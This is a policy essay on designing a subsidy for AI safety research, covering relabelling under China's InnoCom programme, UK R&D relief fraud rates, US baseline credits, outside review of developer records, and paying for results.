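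Unusually many companies reported a research share just above the threshold for their own size, with no such cluster at the thresholds for other sizes. Foreign-owned companies had low tax rates of their own until 2008, and started to cluster only after they lost them. The researchers estimated how many companies would have reported each research share without the tax break. Based on that estimate, the programme raised reported research in 2011 by about 25% among the large companies near enough to the threshold to respond.

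Some of that increase came from relabelling. Chinese companies report research as part of their administrative expenses, alongside office salaries and travel. Among large companies, the other administrative expenses dropped at the threshold by 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research share they needed. Chen and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that participating companies had relabelled an average of 24.2% of the research they reported. The share ranged from 4.3% at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth, and companies with the least promising research opportunities relabelled most.

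A company might also have cut office costs to pay for research, or started counting research it had previously overlooked, so the true share could be lower. The programme also increased real research, by an estimated 16.4% for the median participating company, according to the model.

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), investigates a random sample of claims for research tax relief. According to HMRC's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), error and fraud made up 6.4% of the cost of the reliefs in 2023-24, or £493 million, though the true rate could be from 3.8% to 11.1%. The rate was 11.1% in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies and 1.3% for large businesses. The overall rate had been 17.6% in 2021-22, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). HMRC attributes part of the fall to a form, compulsory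 since 2023, on which companies must describe their research projects.

HMRC's provisional estimate for 2025-26 is 5.3%, or £475 million. HMRC will probably not publish results from random checks of that year's claims until its 2028-29 accounts, so officials running a new subsidy could pay claims for years before learning how much they had paid out wrongly.

The British figures include honest mistakes. They leave out research that met the rules but would have happened anyway. Paying for such research could be the larger problem for a safety subsidy.

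The US federal research credit shows that a legal definition of research can still admit work that involves no experimentation. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) sets out a four-part test for the credit. The spending must count as a domestic research expense. The company must be trying to discover technological information, and it must intend to use that information in a new or improved product, process or piece of software. Finally, "substantially all" of the work must be experimentation. The regulation in eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years* sets that threshold at 80%. A project that reaches it can usually count the rest of its research activities too, so a $100 million project could include up to $20 million of work that involved no experimentation.

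### Paying only for spending above a baseline

Suppose an AI developer reports $100 million of safety spending, $60 million of which it would have spent anyway. A 25% credit on the full amount costs the government $25 million for $40 million of new work, or about 63 cents per new dollar. If the credit covers only spending above a $60 million baseline, it costs $10 million, or 25 cents per new dollar. The developer has the same incentive to do the new work, because it still gets back a quarter of each extra dollar it spends.

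Now suppose the developer also relabels $50 million of ordinary development as safety research.

| Reported spending | Credit on all of it | Credit above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million, no relabelling | $25 million (63 cents per new dollar) | $10 million (25 cents) |
| $150 million, including $50 million relabelled | $37.5 million (94 cents) | $22.5 million (56 cents) |

The baseline saves $15 million in both rows, but relabelling more than doubles the cost of the baseline credit. The government pays s(N + M)/N for each new dollar of spending, where s is the credit rate, N the new spending and M the relabelled spending. Chen and colleagues found that relabelling averaged 24.2% of reported spending in China. If the developer relabelled the same share, M would be about $32 million and the government would pay about 45 cents for each new dollar.

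Chen and colleagues simulated a similar change by replacing InnoCom with an American-style credit on spending above a baseline. They scored each policy by its tax cost relative to the increase in real research, so a lower score means better value. InnoCom scored 2.5. The credit scored 0.15 if nobody relabelled, but 4.13 if companies relabelled as much as they did under InnoCom. The two policies scored the same when the relabelled share was about 14%.

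Relabelling is likely to be more common under a general credit because tax inspectors have to spread their attention over every company that claims it. A safety subsidy might have only a few large claimants, which would make a baseline credit easier to police.

Choosing the baseline is harder, because an assessor cannot observe what a developer would have spent without the subsidy. The U.S. Code's *Credit for increasing research activities* pays 20% of spending above a "base amount", which depends partly on a company's own history. That history is a poor guide in a fast-growing industry. If the developer's safety budget was going to rise from $60 million to $100 million anyway, the government would pay $10 million for no additional safety work.

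Updating the baseline each year creates a different problem. If the baseline is the developer's average safety spending over the previous three years, a one-off extra dollar earns 25 cents of credit now. But it also raises the baseline by 33 cents in each of the next three years, reducing the credit by about 8 cents each year. After three years, the developer has gained only the early use of the money. A baseline that rose with the developer's total research budget would avoid this.

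A developer could also lower its baseline by recording safety work as product development in the years that set the baseline and relabelling it afterwards, or by moving the work to a new subsidiary with no past spending. For the research credit, the IRS prevents the second tactic by treating companies under common control as one taxpayer.

Even an accurate baseline is unfair to developers that took safety seriously early. A developer that has spent $100 million a year for a decade gets nothing for continuing, while a rival that increases its spending from zero to $20 million gets $5 million.

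### Excluding work with commercial uses

Congress could model a safety subsidy on the FDA's test for orphan subsets and cover only work with little use outside safety. Tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon would probably qualify, while most training on human preferences would not.

The assessor would have to judge whether a method could improve ordinary products, often before anyone had tried using it in one. A developer could avoid finding out by testing the method only on dangerous requests until after receiving the subsidy. Drug companies can do something similar because they choose which patients to study.

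A developer might also claim the subsidy for only the qualifying part of a larger project. American tax rules allow this for the research credit. If a whole project fails the test, the company can apply the test to a smaller part. This is reasonable when the safety part really is separate, but the assessor would need to check that the developer had not moved shared costs into it.

The rule would exclude much of the work on interpretability, robustness and security. This loss may be smaller than it looks in the United States, where much of the work with both safety and commercial uses can already earn the general research credit. That credit has nearly the opposite condition, since a company must intend to use the research in its business. Some safety research with no commercial purpose may therefore not qualify, and a narrow safety credit would help to fill that gap.

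Congress would also need to stop developers from claiming both credits for the same work. It could copy the rule for drug companies, which may claim the orphan drug credit for a clinical trial "instead of the research credit".

### Outside review of a developer's records

An outside engineer with access to a developer's records could spot relabelling that a tax inspector would miss. Dated project plans, staff time records, computing logs and code can show who asked for a piece of work and who used it. If the product team had scheduled a project months before the developer called it safety research, that label would be hard to defend.

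Reviewers don't have to check everything if the penalties are high enough. Suppose a false claim is worth V, and a developer that is caught repays V plus a penalty of m times V. With a probability p of being caught, the expected gain is

(1 − p)V − pmV,

which is positive when p is less than 1/(1 + m). If the penalty equals the credit, reviewers have to catch half of all false claims to make cheating unprofitable. If it is four times the credit, they need to catch only a fifth.

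Project-level reporting would help those checking claims decide where to look. For tax years beginning after 2025, the IRS requires many companies to list either the projects that make up 80% of their research spending or their 50 largest. A similar list for safety work would make it easier to spot a developer claiming the same filter under several headings.

Developers would adapt by writing a safety purpose into every project plan. They might also hire advisers who know what reviewers want to read. An HMRC review found that claims submitted with help from specialist agents were more likely to break the rules, according to *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*. The government should choose the reviewers itself, because a reviewer who depends on the developer for future business has a motive to be lenient.

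Heavy record-keeping would discourage small research groups and exploratory work that starts without a plan. While the UK was tightening its rules, claims from small and medium-sized companies fell by about 23%, from 71,905 for 2021-22 to 55,325 for 2022-23, according to HMRC. Some of the missing claims may have been valid. In a report published with HMRC's accounts, the UK's public auditor warns that reducing error and fraud below 1% might cost more than it is worth.

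### Paying for results

The government could instead pay when a developer publishes a working safety tool or reaches a target on a test. The developer would then gain nothing by inflating its reported costs. It might still collect payment for a tool it would have built anyway, but at least other developers could use it.

The assessor would have to test the tool on models the developer had not chosen, using questions the developer had not seen. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references in AI answers, explains that published test questions end up in the data used to train later models and then no longer measure the same thing. Keeping the questions secret solves that problem but prevents outsiders from checking the assessor's work.

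Some valuable research would never earn a payment. A study showing that a popular safeguard fails produces no tool, and some methods for attacking models are too dangerous to publish. Developers would also bear the risk of failure. If a $10 million project has a one in five chance of success, the payment has to exceed $50 million for the project to be worthwhile. Even then, a small laboratory might not be able to wait for the money.

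### Recovering the subsidy from successful products

Several proposals for orphan drugs would make a company repay its tax credit if the drug sold very well. An AI safety subsidy could similarly require repayment if the subsidised work became a major product feature.

An assessor would have to trace the feature back to the subsidised project and estimate how much the feature earned. Estimating this is harder than adding up a drug's sales, because customers usually pay for a whole model. A developer could also try to avoid repayment by rewriting the code, describing the feature as minor or holding it back until the repayment period ended.

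Repayment could also discourage developers from using safety research in their products. Suppose a developer receives a $5 million credit for a $20 million project to develop a method that makes its models less likely to deceive users. If adding the method to its main product would bring in $3 million of extra profit but trigger repayment of the credit, the developer would lose $2 million by making its product safer. The government could waive repayment if the developer published the method for competitors to use, which would preserve most of the public benefit.

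### A narrow definition or a broad one

However the government combines these rules, it still has to define safety research, and any definition will either cover work that developers would do without the subsidy or exclude research that the subsidy could have encouraged. Suppose a 25% credit would persuade a developer to do $10 million of extra interpretability research, but any definition that covers this research also covers $190 million of engineering the developer would do anyway. The government would then pay $50 million in credits, or $5 for each new dollar of research. A narrower definition that excluded both would save the government this money, but the developer wouldn't do the extra research.

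The US Treasury faced a similar choice over the research credit. Tax Notes' *Proposed Regs on Research Credit Issued* reports that the Treasury once proposed to cover only work that went beyond the "common knowledge of skilled professionals" in a field, and that congressional negotiators urged it in 1999 to consider the objections to that standard. The current regulation explicitly exempts research from the standard. A safety subsidy with such a requirement would not pay a developer to adapt a competitor's proven safeguard to its own models, even though this can be some of the most useful work a developer does.

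Whether a broad definition is worth its cost depends on how much other people benefit from the research. Chen and colleagues calculated that InnoCom's social benefits would cover its costs if doubling research across all research-performing companies made each of them about 6.9% more productive through shared knowledge alone. Other estimates they cite put this gain at around 20%. A programme can therefore be worthwhile even when companies relabel a quarter of the research they report. A comparable figure for AI safety would be very difficult to produce, because much of the benefit would be accidents that never happened.

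One compromise is to count a fixed share of the cost of work that has two uses. The IRS does this for software that serves both a company's internal administration and outsiders such as customers. The company separates out anything that serves only outsiders, and under certain conditions it can then count 25% of the remaining research costs. Under the same rule, a developer that spent $40 million on preference training could count $10 million and receive a $2.5 million credit, without proving the purpose of each comparison.

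At that rate the developer gets back only about 6 cents per dollar. That may be too little to change what it does, but it also leaves less to gain from relabelling. In *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024), the relabelled share depends on the tax saved relative to the cost of relabelling. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, cutting the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points.

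A government could therefore pay the full rate for work with little commercial use and a much lower rate for work that also improves products. Because there are only a few large developers, it could afford to have its own reviewers examine their records closely. It would do better to leave out a repayment requirement, unless it waived the debt for developers that published their methods.
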